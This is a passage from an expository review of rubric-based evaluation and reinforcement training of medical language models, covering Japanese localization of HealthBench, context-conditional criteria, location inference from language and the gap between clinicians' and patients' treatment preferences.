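No Japanese physician checked Gemini's judgments, and later data suggest that such judgments are unreliable. For JHealthBench-L, the localized benchmark discussed earlier, GPT-5.5 predicted whether each rubric would need no edits, minor edits or major edits. It agreed with the first Japanese physician on only 33 of 79 rubrics. Two physicians agreed with each other only a little more often, on 43 of 80.

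### Translating against localizing

Localization means rewriting cases and criteria so that they hold in another health system. Hisada and colleagues designed JHealthBench-L to measure what it adds to translation, using two Japanese versions of the same 79 conversations. GPT-5.5 produced the first by translation alone, with 1,030 criteria. The second has 1,022 criteria and went through three more stages:

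1. GPT-5.5 searched the web and proposed changes, citing Japanese government agencies, medical societies and drug package inserts. It could not change any points.
2. A specialist compared the proposal with the translation and the original, then accepted one of the Japanese versions, rewrote the criterion or deleted it.
3. Two other physicians reviewed the result, and a group centred on the project's physician authors settled every objection.

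The project began with 80 cases but dropped one, a request to translate English into French, because it had no sensible Japanese equivalent.

Localization requires more than replacing names. The project briefed its physicians with an Italian conversation about cough syrup, in which one criterion penalized a claim about the product's ingredients. A Japanese syrup has different ingredients, so changing only the name would have made the criterion penalize an accurate statement. The reviewers caught five criteria that looked Japanese at first glance but still had foreign assumptions. One named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question.

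To compare the two versions, the team collected three answers per conversation from each of 18 language models. In 44 cases the conversation was identical in both versions, so the same answers could be graded with both rubrics. Because grading is slightly inconsistent, 7.3% of verdicts changed even when the criterion and its points stayed the same. The other rates in the table are meaningful only when compared with this 7.3% baseline.

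| Criteria | Verdicts that differed between versions |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.3% |
| Only translated again | 10.7% |
| All with modified text | 17.7% |
| Adapted because the original premise fails in Japan | 25.5% |
| Modified during the final review | 28.3% |

Modified criteria changed verdicts about ten percentage points more often than grading noise would explain. Some of that difference arose because the physicians also repaired defects in the original rubrics. The adapted criteria better measure the effect of moving to another country, and about a quarter of their verdicts changed.

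Two language models later sorted the criteria by reason for change. Every time, both classified 335 of the 1,022 criteria, about a third, as changed to fit Japan. That share is probably higher than in HealthBench as a whole, because the team drew its cases from a pool in which GPT-5.5 had rated only a tenth as usable without edits.

Average scores hardly moved. Across the 18 models, the mean rose from 0.424 with the translated rubrics to 0.451 with the localized ones. The order of the models also stayed much the same, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817. This statistic takes every possible pair of models and compares how many keep their order with how many swap:

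tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Eighteen models make 153 pairs. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.817 means that 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped. Someone choosing a model from the translated leaderboard would usually make the same choice from the localized one.

### A call to the wrong ambulance

One of the 44 identical conversations is the chest-pain case from Brazil. Its original rubric gave 9 points for telling the user to call the Brazilian emergency services. In the translated version, the user writes in Japanese, but the criterion still requires a Brazilian number.

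None of the 54 answers met the original criterion. After localization changed the emergency number to Japan's 119, 48 of them did. The other six advised calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department but didn't give the number.

An answer from Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, not to drive, and to use #7119, a Japanese advice line, if unsure. It scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the localized one, although the verdict changed on only four of 25 criteria. It also lost points on the translated rubric for not telling the user to take aspirin. Hisada and colleagues picked this case because it shows the problem clearly, so the differences will be smaller in most cases.

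The emergency-call criterion had almost no effect on the ranking of the models because all 18 lost the same nine points. Large errors in opposite directions can also cancel within an average, even for one kind of question. The average score for conversations about triage, or how urgently someone needs care, barely changed, while the average for those about managing a chronic disease rose by 0.041.

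A rubric reward works differently, because GRPO compares answers to the same question from one model. As long as every answer in the group gives 119, the translated criterion has no effect, and the model loses a chance to learn something important. But if one answer in a group of eight happens to include the Brazilian number, and the answers are otherwise equally good, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Training would then make the model more likely to give a Japanese patient the Brazilian number. The aspirin criterion could do harm sooner, since a model is much more likely to mention aspirin by chance than a foreign telephone number.

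Tests of a trained model have the same weakness, because a model trained on translated rubrics would score higher on other translated rubrics as it learned the foreign advice. On Japan-specific criteria with negative points, answers incurred the penalty 7.1 percentage points less often under the localized rubrics. In training, each penalty that localization removed would have discouraged an answer that Japanese physicians consider acceptable.

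### Can guidelines replace the expert's opinion?

Mutisya and colleagues propose tying rewards to dated guidelines, which would address this. They would use GRADE, a system for rating how certain the evidence behind a recommendation is, to give more points to criteria with stronger evidence. "Contextual override" rules would allow exceptions for local conditions, and the reward would also take account of what later happens to patients.

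The main advantage is that a developer could trace each criterion to its origin. If the criterion about a systolic pressure below 120 were labelled with the name and date of the American guideline, a developer preparing a model for Europe could find it and every other criterion from that source. When a single author writes a criterion, nobody may know whether the number came from a guideline, a hospital protocol or memory.

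Evidence-based weights would affect training less than they seem to. The American guideline recommends drugs for high-risk patients but only considers them reasonable for low-risk ones. However, when answers differ only on that criterion, GRPO's scaling gives the weaker recommendation as much influence on the model as the stronger one, regardless of how many points each carries.

Guidelines also contain expert opinion. The 2025 American guideline gives its strongest class of recommendation to testing all newly diagnosed patients for protein in the urine. Kanbay and colleagues report that this recommendation is based on expert consensus. They consider the change clinically important, and it may well be right. But a criterion tied to it would still rest on a committee's judgment, which reflects more people's views than one physician's opinion but is the same kind of evidence.

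The harder problem is choosing whose guideline to use. For China, *ClinConsensus* does this with a general criterion that puts Chinese guidelines first. Its senior clinicians also audited about a fifth of the cases for agreement with both Chinese and international guidelines. That audit works only where the two sets agree, and the "international" guidelines on blood pressure don't agree with each other.

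Automation can hide the choice of guideline. *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes a system that retrieves medical evidence, splits it into single facts and turns them into criteria. A second program then looks for facts the rubric has missed. If the search returns the American guideline for a question about blood pressure, the American threshold becomes a fact to cover, and the second program makes sure the rubric includes it, even if nobody has decided that American guidance should apply.

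Some projects avoid the conflict by serving one country. Hisada and colleagues cite HealthBench-BR, for which Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) wrote new questions from Brazil's official guidelines instead of adapting existing rubrics. This works well for a model that only Brazilians will use, but a global model would need a similar set for each country, or a rule for choosing among them. Hisada and colleagues also cite a 2026 *European Radiology* article by Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues on cultural bias in how language models follow neuroradiology guidelines, as evidence that US-centred assumptions often don't transfer. So the problem extends to reading brain scans, which might seem to depend less on local customs than dietary advice does.

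Guidelines help less where much of the care happens outside them. *Africa Health Check* (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested medical language models on African herbal medicine with multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. Without guidance in the prompt, the models kept choosing Western treatments. Adding cultural context reduced this tendency, more in some models than in others.

A preference for Western treatment isn't always an error, since a herbal remedy may be useless or harmful. But a patient who already takes one needs to know whether it is safe to take with their tablets. If the chosen guideline covers only the tablets, a rubric built from it will give no points for asking about the remedy. Mutisya and colleagues' override rules could add that question, but someone who knows the local remedies would have to write it.

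## Can criteria depend on the user's location, setting or profession?

Mutisya and colleagues propose override rules that would let a criterion apply to some users and not to others. Location is the obvious reason for such a rule, but profession and available equipment matter too. A nurse and a parent in the same town need different answers, and so do two nurses if only one has an X-ray machine.

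A developer can handle these differences in three ways. Using one rubric for all users takes the least work, but it applies the standards of its author's setting to everyone. Separate localized rubrics, such as JHealthBench-L, avoid this problem, but each repeats the criteria that hold everywhere, so a developer who finds a mistake in one of those criteria has to correct it in every rubric. The third option is a single rubric in which some criteria are context-conditional, meaning they apply only when a stated fact about the user or setting holds, such as "the user is a parent" or "the clinic has no X-ray machine".

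### Counting only what applies

A conditional criterion has to drop out of both halves of the score when its condition fails:

score = Σ cᵢmᵢwᵢ ÷ Σ cᵢ max(wᵢ, 0)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, mᵢ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, and cᵢ is 1 if the criterion's condition holds and 0 if not. If a criterion has no condition, cᵢ is always 1.

Writing "if the user is in India" into the criterion's text doesn't have the same effect. For a user in Japan, a yes-or-no grader must either mark the criterion as met, which gives every answer unearned points, or mark it as unmet, which lowers every score.

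In a constructed example, a user writes that a two-year-old has a fever and is taking 46 breaths a minute, and asks what to do. The user may be a nurse in a clinic without imaging in a malaria area, a doctor in a tertiary hospital where malaria doesn't occur, or a parent at home. The clinic's criteria follow the World Health Organization's charts for the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness, which health workers can use without an X-ray or a laboratory. At this age, 40 or more breaths a minute counts as fast. A child with fast breathing and no danger signs gets oral amoxicillin, and a child with any danger sign goes to hospital urgently. The weights and the other two sets of criteria are invented.

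| Criterion | Weight | Clinic | Hospital | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists danger signs, such as convulsions or being unable to drink | +8 | on | on | on |
| States that 46 breaths a minute is fast at this age | +4 | on | on | on |
| Recommends oral amoxicillin if there are no danger signs | +6 | on | – | – |
| Recommends a malaria test | +4 | on | – | – |
| Delays treatment until the child has had an X-ray | −5 | on | – | – |
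| Recommends measuring blood oxygen | +5 | – | on | – |
| Recommends an X-ray if the child is ill enough to be admitted | +4 | – | on | – |
| Tells the user to have the child examined today | +6 | – | – | on |
| Explains any medical terms | +3 | – | – | on |
| Suggests using leftover antibiotics | −8 | – | – | on |

The clinic's criteria total 22 positive points, and the other two sets total 21 each. An answer that meets every hospital criterion and does nothing else scores 21/21 for the doctor, but 12/22, or 0.55, for the nurse. If it also told the nurse to wait for an X-ray, it would score 7/22, or 0.32.

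If every criterion applied to every user, the rubric would be worth 40 points and the ideal hospital answer would score only 0.53. A long answer covering all three settings would score highest. An answer to a parent would also earn 6 points for recommending amoxicillin, even though the parent can't examine the child's chest.

The formula's denominator keeps benchmark scores comparable between users. In GRPO, the denominator cancels out because all the answers to one question share it, so training depends only on switching the right criteria on and off in the numerator.

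### What HealthBench already does

HealthBench's conversations fall into seven themes, three of which concern context. Ravichandran and colleagues describe "global health" as testing whether a model adapts its advice to places with different resources, norms and diseases, and "context-seeking" as testing whether it notices that important details are missing and asks for them. The third, "expertise-tailored communication", concerns whether an answer suits a professional or a layperson. In scores that Hisada and colleagues compiled in 2025, two of these themes were among the hardest for GPT-4.1.

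| Theme | Conversations | GPT-4.1, English | GPT-4.1, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,098 | 0.398 | 0.338 |
| Context-seeking | 594 | 0.377 | 0.329 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | 0.575 | 0.544 |
| All conversations | 5,000 | 0.479 | 0.446 |

Scores on the two hardest of these themes also fell the most in Japanese. The grader still used the original English criteria, so some of the drop may come from criteria that don't fit Japan.

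Each HealthBench conversation has its own rubric, so the physician who writes it can take the user's situation into account without stating it as a condition. Hisada and colleagues summarize one criterion from a conversation with a health professional about cystic fibrosis. The answer must explain that the usual antibiotics are insufficient if *Mycobacterium abscessus* is present, and that the patient needs several drugs. Another kind of criterion requires an American or Russian hotline number for a user with suicidal thoughts. A developer who reuses these criteria has to work out from the text that the first suits a clinician and the second suits one country.

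*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dey and colleagues of a chatbot that gives Indian women information on sexual and reproductive health in local languages. Under HealthBench criteria, the chatbot's dietary advice lost credit because it didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and its breastfeeding advice failed because it left out American federal law. Both criteria might be reasonable if they applied only to users in the United States.

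HealthBench labels some conversations as having enough context or not enough. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* reports that physicians' grades split on 35.3% of cases without enough context and 25.8% of cases with enough, and grades also split more often when other information is missing. Physicians may be filling in the missing facts from their own practice, in which case stating the conditions would remove some of the disagreement.

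### Do models adapt when they know the location?

In the largest test so far, a Google team compared the American and international editions of 82 topics in BMJ Best Practice, a clinical reference work (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*). A language model turned the differences into 731 pairs of cases, each with one set of criteria for the United States and another for the international edition. Seven Gemini models wrote management plans from prompts that stated the region, and one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, graded all the plans.

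| Information given to the model | US plans that followed the guidance | International plans that followed the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Region only | about 69% | about 58% |
| Region and web search | about 69% | about 62% |
| Region and the matching edition | 82.4% | 77.0% |

(The first two rows follow from the averages and differences that the paper reports.)

The models responded to location, but sometimes only superficially. In international cases, they might mention British NHS pathways or the emergency number 999 while applying American thresholds for diagnosis or treatment. A model could therefore satisfy a rubric that rewards local terms without giving locally appropriate care, so the criteria need to test which threshold or drug the model chooses. The standard in the "international" edition also combines American guidelines with British, European and other ones, so a model could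 follow it closely and still give the wrong advice for a particular country.

Naming a country in the prompt can also change an answer that should stay the same. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, gave two small open models the records of people in Bangladesh and asked whether each had chronic kidney disease. They kept 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, 65 of them with the disease, and changed only the country in the prompt. Depending on the country, Qwen3 8B then detected as few as 50 of the 65 cases. The countries that produced similar results didn't have similar rates of kidney disease or similar health systems. Because the experiment included only cases the models had classified correctly, it can't show whether changing the country would have corrected other mistakes. Moving to another country doesn't change whether a patient has chronic kidney disease,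 so a rubric for this task should require the same diagnosis for every country.

### Do models guess the location from language?

In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) wrote the same case in six languages, describing a 38-year-old who has had a headache for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered each version 30 times, first with no location and then with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

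| Language | Sent to the emergency room, no location | Sent to the emergency room, US stated |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate to 6.7%, and translating the Japanese message into English raised it from 0% to 36.7%. Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and applies that country's habits.

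That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If language affected the advice only through the assumed country, stating the country should have made the rates similar. With the country stated, they still ranged from 40.0% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. The experiment covers only one model and one case, and Wong had no clinicians' answers to show which rate was right, but it is still good evidence that language can change the recommended action. The model's explanations never mentioned location, so a grader reading a single answer could not tell that it was based on an assumed location.

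Language is a poor guide to location. Bui and colleagues point out that a question in Spanish may come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. They asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether medical answers should stay the same across languages or adapt to the culture of the language used. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States favoured adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. Respondents could also answer "other", but the researchers assigned those answers to one of the two positions where they could and excluded the rest. A conditional criterion offers a third position, since it can require advice to vary with the user's location but not with the language.

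### When the user doesn't say

Often the message leaves out the fact on which a condition depends. A rubric can then reward the following steps:

1. **Give the advice that holds everywhere.** If a feverish child can't drink, the parent should get emergency care now in any country. The rubric could give +8 for opening with this and −8 for making the parent answer a question first.
2. **Check whether the missing fact matters.** If it wouldn't change the rest of the answer, a question only wastes the user's time, and the rubric could give −2 for asking it.
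3. **State the rules if there are only a few.** A blood pressure of 134/86 is stage 1 hypertension under the American guideline but not under the European ones. The rubric could give +5 for stating both, with the region for each, and −5 for presenting one as universal.
4. **Ask if there are too many.** A child's next vaccine depends on the national schedule. The rubric could give +5 for asking where the family lives and −6 for assuming a country.

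The developer also has to score answers by what the message reveals, even if the user's true location is on file. Suppose 80% of users are American, the message doesn't show where the user is, and the rubric uses the true location to give +6 for the right country's rule and −6 for the wrong one. Asking for the user's location earns +5. Assuming the user is American earns an average of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points, so asking scores higher on average.

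GRPO would still teach the model to assume the user is American. If half the answers in each group assume this and half ask for the location, assuming gets an advantage of +1 when the user is American and −1 otherwise, because GRPO's scaling removes the difference between losing by one point and losing by eleven. Four in five questions then push the model towards assuming. If the rubric instead penalizes any unsupported assumption when the location is unknown, every question pushes the model towards asking.

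### Objections to conditional criteria

Conditions attach to single criteria, so an author doesn't need a separate rubric for every combination of country, setting and user. With ten countries, three settings and two kinds of user, that would take 60 rubrics for one question. If the conditions don't interact, the author needs at most 15 groups of conditional criteria (10 + 3 + 2). But some do interact, as in the amoxicillin criterion, which depends on both the clinic's equipment and the user's profession.

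A shortage of data is harder to overcome, because a model learns little from a condition that holds for only a few training questions, and it may start with little information about the place concerned. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could supply correct guideline titles. No model exceeded 60% for any country, region or international organization, and four models scored 0% for one of the smaller international bodies. Developers can create more questions by changing the stated location in existing ones, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did with their pairs. But someone still has to write or check the criteria, and if only one Ghanaian physician does so, her habits become the model's standard for Ghana.

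A wrong guess about location can also do more harm than no adaptation. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave models the wrong region's edition, they followed the correct guidance less often than models given no edition. A developer can check for wrong guesses by asking the same question in several languages with the same stated location. GRPO alone won't reveal them because it only compares answers to one version of a question.

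The most serious objection to conditional criteria is that they could entrench a lower standard of care in poorer places. If the condition for the amoxicillin criterion were "the user is in Malawi", the model might learn not to mention X-rays to anyone there, including a doctor in a hospital that has a machine. Making the condition "no X-ray is available" avoids this, and the criterion stops applying once the clinic gets a machine. Rewarding the model for recommending an X-ray that the nurse can't order wouldn't improve the child's care. The rubric could add points for explaining when the child should go to a better-equipped hospital, so that the model's advice isn't limited to what the clinic can provide.

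## Do clinicians' criteria match what patients want?

Two patients in the same clinic, with the same illness and the same equipment available, can still want different treatment. For example, warfarin, a drug that slows clotting, prevents many of the strokes caused by atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. Trials can measure how often patients have strokes and bleeds, but not how many bleeds are worth accepting to avoid one stroke. Wennberg calls this kind of choice preference-sensitive, and a rubric author who gives points for recommending warfarin makes it for the user.

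### Strokes against bleeds

In *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, Devereaux, Fahey and colleagues (2001) interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of developing it, all in Nova Scotia, Canada.

Their method was a probability trade-off, which Alonso-Coello, Montori and colleagues (2008) describe in *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, their plan for a follow-up. The interviewer uses illustrated boards to explain what a stroke and a serious bleed are like. She then keeps the drug's benefit fixed and changes the number of extra bleeds it causes, alternating between high and low numbers, until she finds the most the person would accept. She also finds the smallest number of prevented strokes that would make the drug worth taking.

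| Average threshold, per 100 people over two years | Patients | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 | 6.7 |

Only the difference in the second row could easily be due to chance. If warfarin caused 14 extra bleeds, a patient with the average threshold for patients would still take it, but a physician with the average threshold for physicians would reject it. The two groups' thresholds overlapped, though. If the thresholds in each group follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen physician would accept more bleeds than a randomly chosen patient about 22% of the time.

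Alonso-Coello, Devereaux and colleagues note that the physicians in effect treated a severe stomach or bowel bleed as about equal to a stroke, yet the interviewers had described the bleed as temporary and half of the strokes as causing major disability or death. They also said little about deaths or the inconvenience of warfarin, and the physicians may have accounted for both from experience.

The 2015 follow-up by Alonso-Coello and colleagues, *Values and preferences for oral antithrombotic therapy in patients with atrial fibrillation*, did not find the same gap. They asked 96 outpatients and 96 physicians how many extra bleeds they would accept if warfarin prevented three more strokes per 100 people than aspirin did. The median answer was 10 in both groups, but patients' answers ranged from 0 to 100 and physicians' from 0 to 50. One cluster, made up only of patients, would accept more than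 35.

One stroke counts for about three bleeds at the median, but for at least twelve in that cluster. A criterion based on the median would suit people in the middle and give the others advice they don't want. Replacing the physicians with an equal number of patients would not have moved the median in this case, so a rubric would do better to reward finding out how the user weighs strokes against bleeds.

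### No fixed correction

Montgomery and Fahey, in *How do patients' treatment preferences compare with those of clinicians?*, review studies on several conditions and find that patients are sometimes more willing than clinicians to accept treatment and sometimes less willing. In a Canadian study of mild high blood pressure, 92% of family physicians but only 68% of patients wanted drug treatment when the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 5%. With chemotherapy, patients were more willing. Those about to start it would accept harsh treatment for a 1% chance of cure, whereas cancer doctors, nurses, general practitioners and members of the public wanted a chance of 10% to 50%.

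Findings from cancer studies are also mixed. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 studies in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*. In discrete choice experiments, patients ranked health benefits higher than physicians did, and physicians ranked side effects higher. From the other studies, Zhang and colleagues conclude that patients would accept more risk or less benefit than physicians, but the results in their table are more mixed. Canadian patients with low rectal cancer would accept a 20% chance of the tumour regrowing locally to avoid major surgery, while physicians would accept only 5%. However, Dutch patients with endometrial cancer would accept additional chemotherapy only if it raised five-year survival by at least ten percentage points, while physicians required only five.

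*Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences* (Harrison, Milbers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed choice experiments across medicine. According to Zhang and colleagues, the review found that providers cared more about outcomes such as mortality, while patients cared more about the process of treatment, including waiting times. So a developer has to ask patients about the condition in question, and can't fix a physician's rubric with a standard adjustment such as halving the points for side effects.

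### Patients on outcome panels

Medical researchers have some experience of asking patients what they want. A core outcome set is a list of results that every trial of a condition should measure. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* warns that such lists may serve researchers' needs rather than patients'. It mentions a systematic review in which none of the included trials had measured the outcomes that the review's patient advisers picked out as particularly important.

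Rheumatoid arthritis is the best-known case. OMERACT, an international group that develops outcome measures for rheumatology, had a core set that covered pain, swollen joints and disability but not fatigue. Patients who joined its meetings from 2002 identified fatigue as a major part of the disease, and the group later recommended that trials measure it too. Patients could correct many rubrics in the same way, by adding criteria that professionals left out without overruling the existing ones.

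The James Lind Alliance, a British initiative, involves patients earlier, when research priorities are set. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on which unanswered questions researchers should study first, usually as a top ten list. This changes the research agenda and only later, if at all, the standard of care.

Even when a panel includes patients, its voting rules can override what they want. Suppose 90 physicians and 10 patients vote on a criterion that needs 70% support. If every patient and half of the physicians want it, it gets 55% and fails. Counting each group's votes separately would show that all the patients wanted it. *Determining core quality of life outcomes for patients with vulvar cancer* compares groups this way. Patients and their partners each rated outcomes drawn from their own group's interviews, and professionals rated both lists.

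Patients may also defer to professionals. Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013), in *Core outcome set development*, designed a test of this for oesophageal cancer surgery. After 185 patients and 126 professionals rated 67 items, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either only their own group's ratings or both groups' ratings before rating again. A rubric developer could use the same design to see whether patients drop a criterion once they learn that physicians dislike it.

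Patient panels have recruitment problems similar to those of physician panels. *Patient participation in Delphi surveys to develop core outcome sets* (Barrington, Young and Williamson, 2021) found that researchers reported little about who the patients were and seldom translated the surveys into local languages.

### One answer, two panels

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 written consultations between Chinese cancer patients and 17 oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer then rated both sets of answers. Both panels rated empathy on the same five-level scale, and the table gives the share of answers in the top two levels.

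| Topic and source of answer | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining symptoms and tests: physician | 6% | 62% |
| Explaining symptoms and tests: GPT-4 | 76% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions: physician | 30% | 70% |
| Treatment decisions: GPT-4 | 47% | 17% |

The panels disagreed about completeness too. On treatment decisions, the oncologists rated about 97% of the physicians' answers and 98% of GPT-4's as fully complete. Patients considered 88% of the physicians' answers at least moderately complete, but only 65% of GPT-4's. The oncologists looked for clinically significant omissions, while the patients judged whether the answer addressed all their questions. An answer can pass one test and fail the other, so unless a criterion defines "complete", the score depends on who interprets the word.

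Bai's result on empathy is unusual. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a meta-analysis, found higher empathy ratings for AI in 13 of 15 studies, although it cautions that the studies relied on proxy raters. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports an advantage for AI whether patients, clinicians or third parties did the rating. Bai's panel had only three oncologists, so their taste may explain part of the reversal. Another explanation may be that people deciding on cancer treatment want something other than warm phrasing.

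In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each answered 30 general health questions from a public medical forum. On a scale of 1 to 5, five physicians scored the answers on accuracy, completeness, urgency, logic and potential harm, and ten lay people scored them on trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on them. The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, while the lay raters liked all three about equally.

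For ChatGPT, lay people tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more complete and accurate. This is weak evidence for the common complaint that experts ask for too much detail. Five physician measures and three lay measures give 15 possible correlations for each of the three models, so one or two of the 45 could look significant by chance. The lay raters were also mostly young Europeans with some university education, and they were judging other people's symptoms.

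Neither study tested reactions to referral advice or measured reassurance separately. Bai and colleagues removed the chatbot's recommendations to seek professional help before anyone rated the answers, because they would have revealed which answers came from the chatbot. In Afolabi's study, only the physicians rated urgency. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), clinicians' judgments of the value of unrequested health education differed from those of a panel of language models. This is relevant to length, but the comparison doesn't include patients' views.

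### Whose interest does a cautious criterion serve?

Physicians often want an answer to recommend an in-person visit or list every warning sign. Such criteria can protect both the user and the professional, so it is hard to tell why physicians want them.

| Criterion | Benefit to the user | Benefit to a professional | Possible cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends an in-person visit | An examination may find what a message can't | Avoids responsibility for a remote diagnosis | A fee or a day's pay for a problem that would have cleared up |
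| Lists every warning sign | May identify a rare emergency | A full list is easier to defend afterwards | The likeliest signs get lost among the others |
| Avoids a definite diagnosis | Prevents false certainty | Fewer provable mistakes | No plain answer to a plain question |
| States that the answer isn't medical advice | Little, if the user already knows | Some legal protection | Less room for useful advice |

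The surgeons who reviewed rubrics for CLR-voyance openly valued exhaustive answers because an omission could amount to negligence. A similar worry might explain the physicians' caution about warfarin, since a bleed can look like the prescriber's fault, while a stroke looks like the result of the disease.

One way to test this comes from the plan by Alonso-Coello and colleagues, who randomly assigned clinicians to answer either as if they were the patient or as if they were advising one. A developer could do the same with rubric authors. If physicians ask for 15 warning signs when advising a patient but would want only the four most likely for themselves, the other 11 probably partly reflect professional caution. Some of those 11 may still be worth keeping, because physicians already know them and patients may not.

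### Facts, dangers and goals

Clinicians have a better claim than patients to decide what is true and what is dangerous. Patients can't tell from experience whether two drugs interact, and Afolabi's lay raters didn't distinguish between models that physicians told apart. Patients may also ask for things that don't help them. In a British survey that Montgomery and Fahey describe, 72% of adults with acute chest infections wanted antibiotics, which are likely to do little for most such illnesses. The doctors thought 22% of the antibiotics they prescribed were probably or definitely unnecessary, and patients' expectations were the non-clinical influence they mentioned most. A rubric written by these patients might have rewarded prescribing antibiotics.

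In an American study in the same review, though, patients' satisfaction was unrelated to whether they got antibiotics. It depended on whether they understood the illness and felt that the doctor had spent enough time with them. A developer who asks patients only what they want a model to recommend could miss this.

Patients have a stronger claim than clinicians to decide the goals of treatment and which burdens are acceptable. Montgomery and Fahey describe their study of 97 people with atrial fibrillation, which combined how each person valued strokes, bleeds and treatment with the medical probabilities. The analysis favored not taking warfarin for 38 of them, but a guideline based on age would have recommended treatment for 87% of those 38. A physician who turned that guideline into a rubric criterion would penalize the advice that best matched these patients' values.

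It also matters which patients a developer asks. In a study of rectal cancer, people who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one at 0.92 on a scale where 1 is full health. Physicians rated it at 0.91, but patients who had avoided a colostomy with radiotherapy rated it at 0.80. Patients facing a treatment may therefore overestimate its burden, so a panel should include some who have lived with it. Studies of people with breast cancer and people having joint replacements also found that many wanted the clinician to take the lead in decisions. A criterion that makes every user weigh the options would not suit them.

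### Testing a divided rubric

In a hypothetical example, a 70-year-old with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation asks a chatbot whether to take a drug that prevents clots. Clinicians write the criteria on facts and dangers, and patients write those on goals and burdens. Each set is worth 20 points.

| Author | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | States how far the drug reduces the risk of stroke | +6 |
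| Clinicians | States that it can cause serious bleeding | +6 |
| Clinicians | Lists signs of bleeding that need emergency care | +5 |
| Clinicians | Recommends discussing the decision with a doctor | +3 |
| Patients | Explains what taking the drug involves day to day | +7 |
| Patients | Asks whether the user is more worried about a stroke or a bleed | +7 |
| Patients | Takes less than a minute to read | +6 |

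Answer A meets all the clinicians' criteria and none of the patients'. Answer B meets all the patients' criteria, explains the benefit and recommends seeing a doctor. It asks whether the user is more worried about a stroke or a bleed, but it doesn't state that the drug can cause serious bleeding or list the emergency signs. Answer C covers the benefit, the bleeding risk, the emergency signs, daily life and the user's worries, but takes three minutes to read and doesn't mention a doctor. If the three answers form a GRPO group, their advantages depend on how the developer combines the two lists.

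| Reward | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' criteria only | +1.01 | −1.36 | +0.36 |
| Patients' criteria only | −1.35 | +1.03 | +0.32 |
| Both, added together | −1.39 | +0.49 | +0.91 |
| Both, but patients' points count only if the answer covers bleeding and its emergency signs | 0 | −1.22 | +1.22 |

Adding the lists ranks C first but still encourages B, even though B never warns that the drug can cause serious bleeding. The condition in the last row corrects this. The same precaution is sensible for empathy, since *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher empathy ratings sometimes went with weaker agreement with scientific consensus and greater potential for harm.

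The condition gives clinicians a veto, however, and they could extend it to criteria that aren't about danger. If every answer had to list 15 warning signs before the patients' points counted, no answer could satisfy the one-minute criterion. Clinicians could say how likely each sign is and how serious its cause is, and patients could decide how long a list they would read. Clinicians should probably make the final decision about emergencies, because a user who overlooks one can't correct the mistake later.

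Physicians or language models wrote the criteria for HealthBench, ClinAlign and CLR-voyance, so those projects can't show what a model would learn from patients' rubrics. To find out, a developer could have patients and clinicians write separate rubrics for the same few thousand questions, then train one copy of a model on each set and a third on the divided version. New patients and clinicians would judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. Both groups should use the same scales, which Afolabi's raters did not. The most useful measure would be whether users with real decisions say, weeks later, that they understood the advice, followed it, and would make the same choice again.

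## Do rubrics inherit conflicts of interest?

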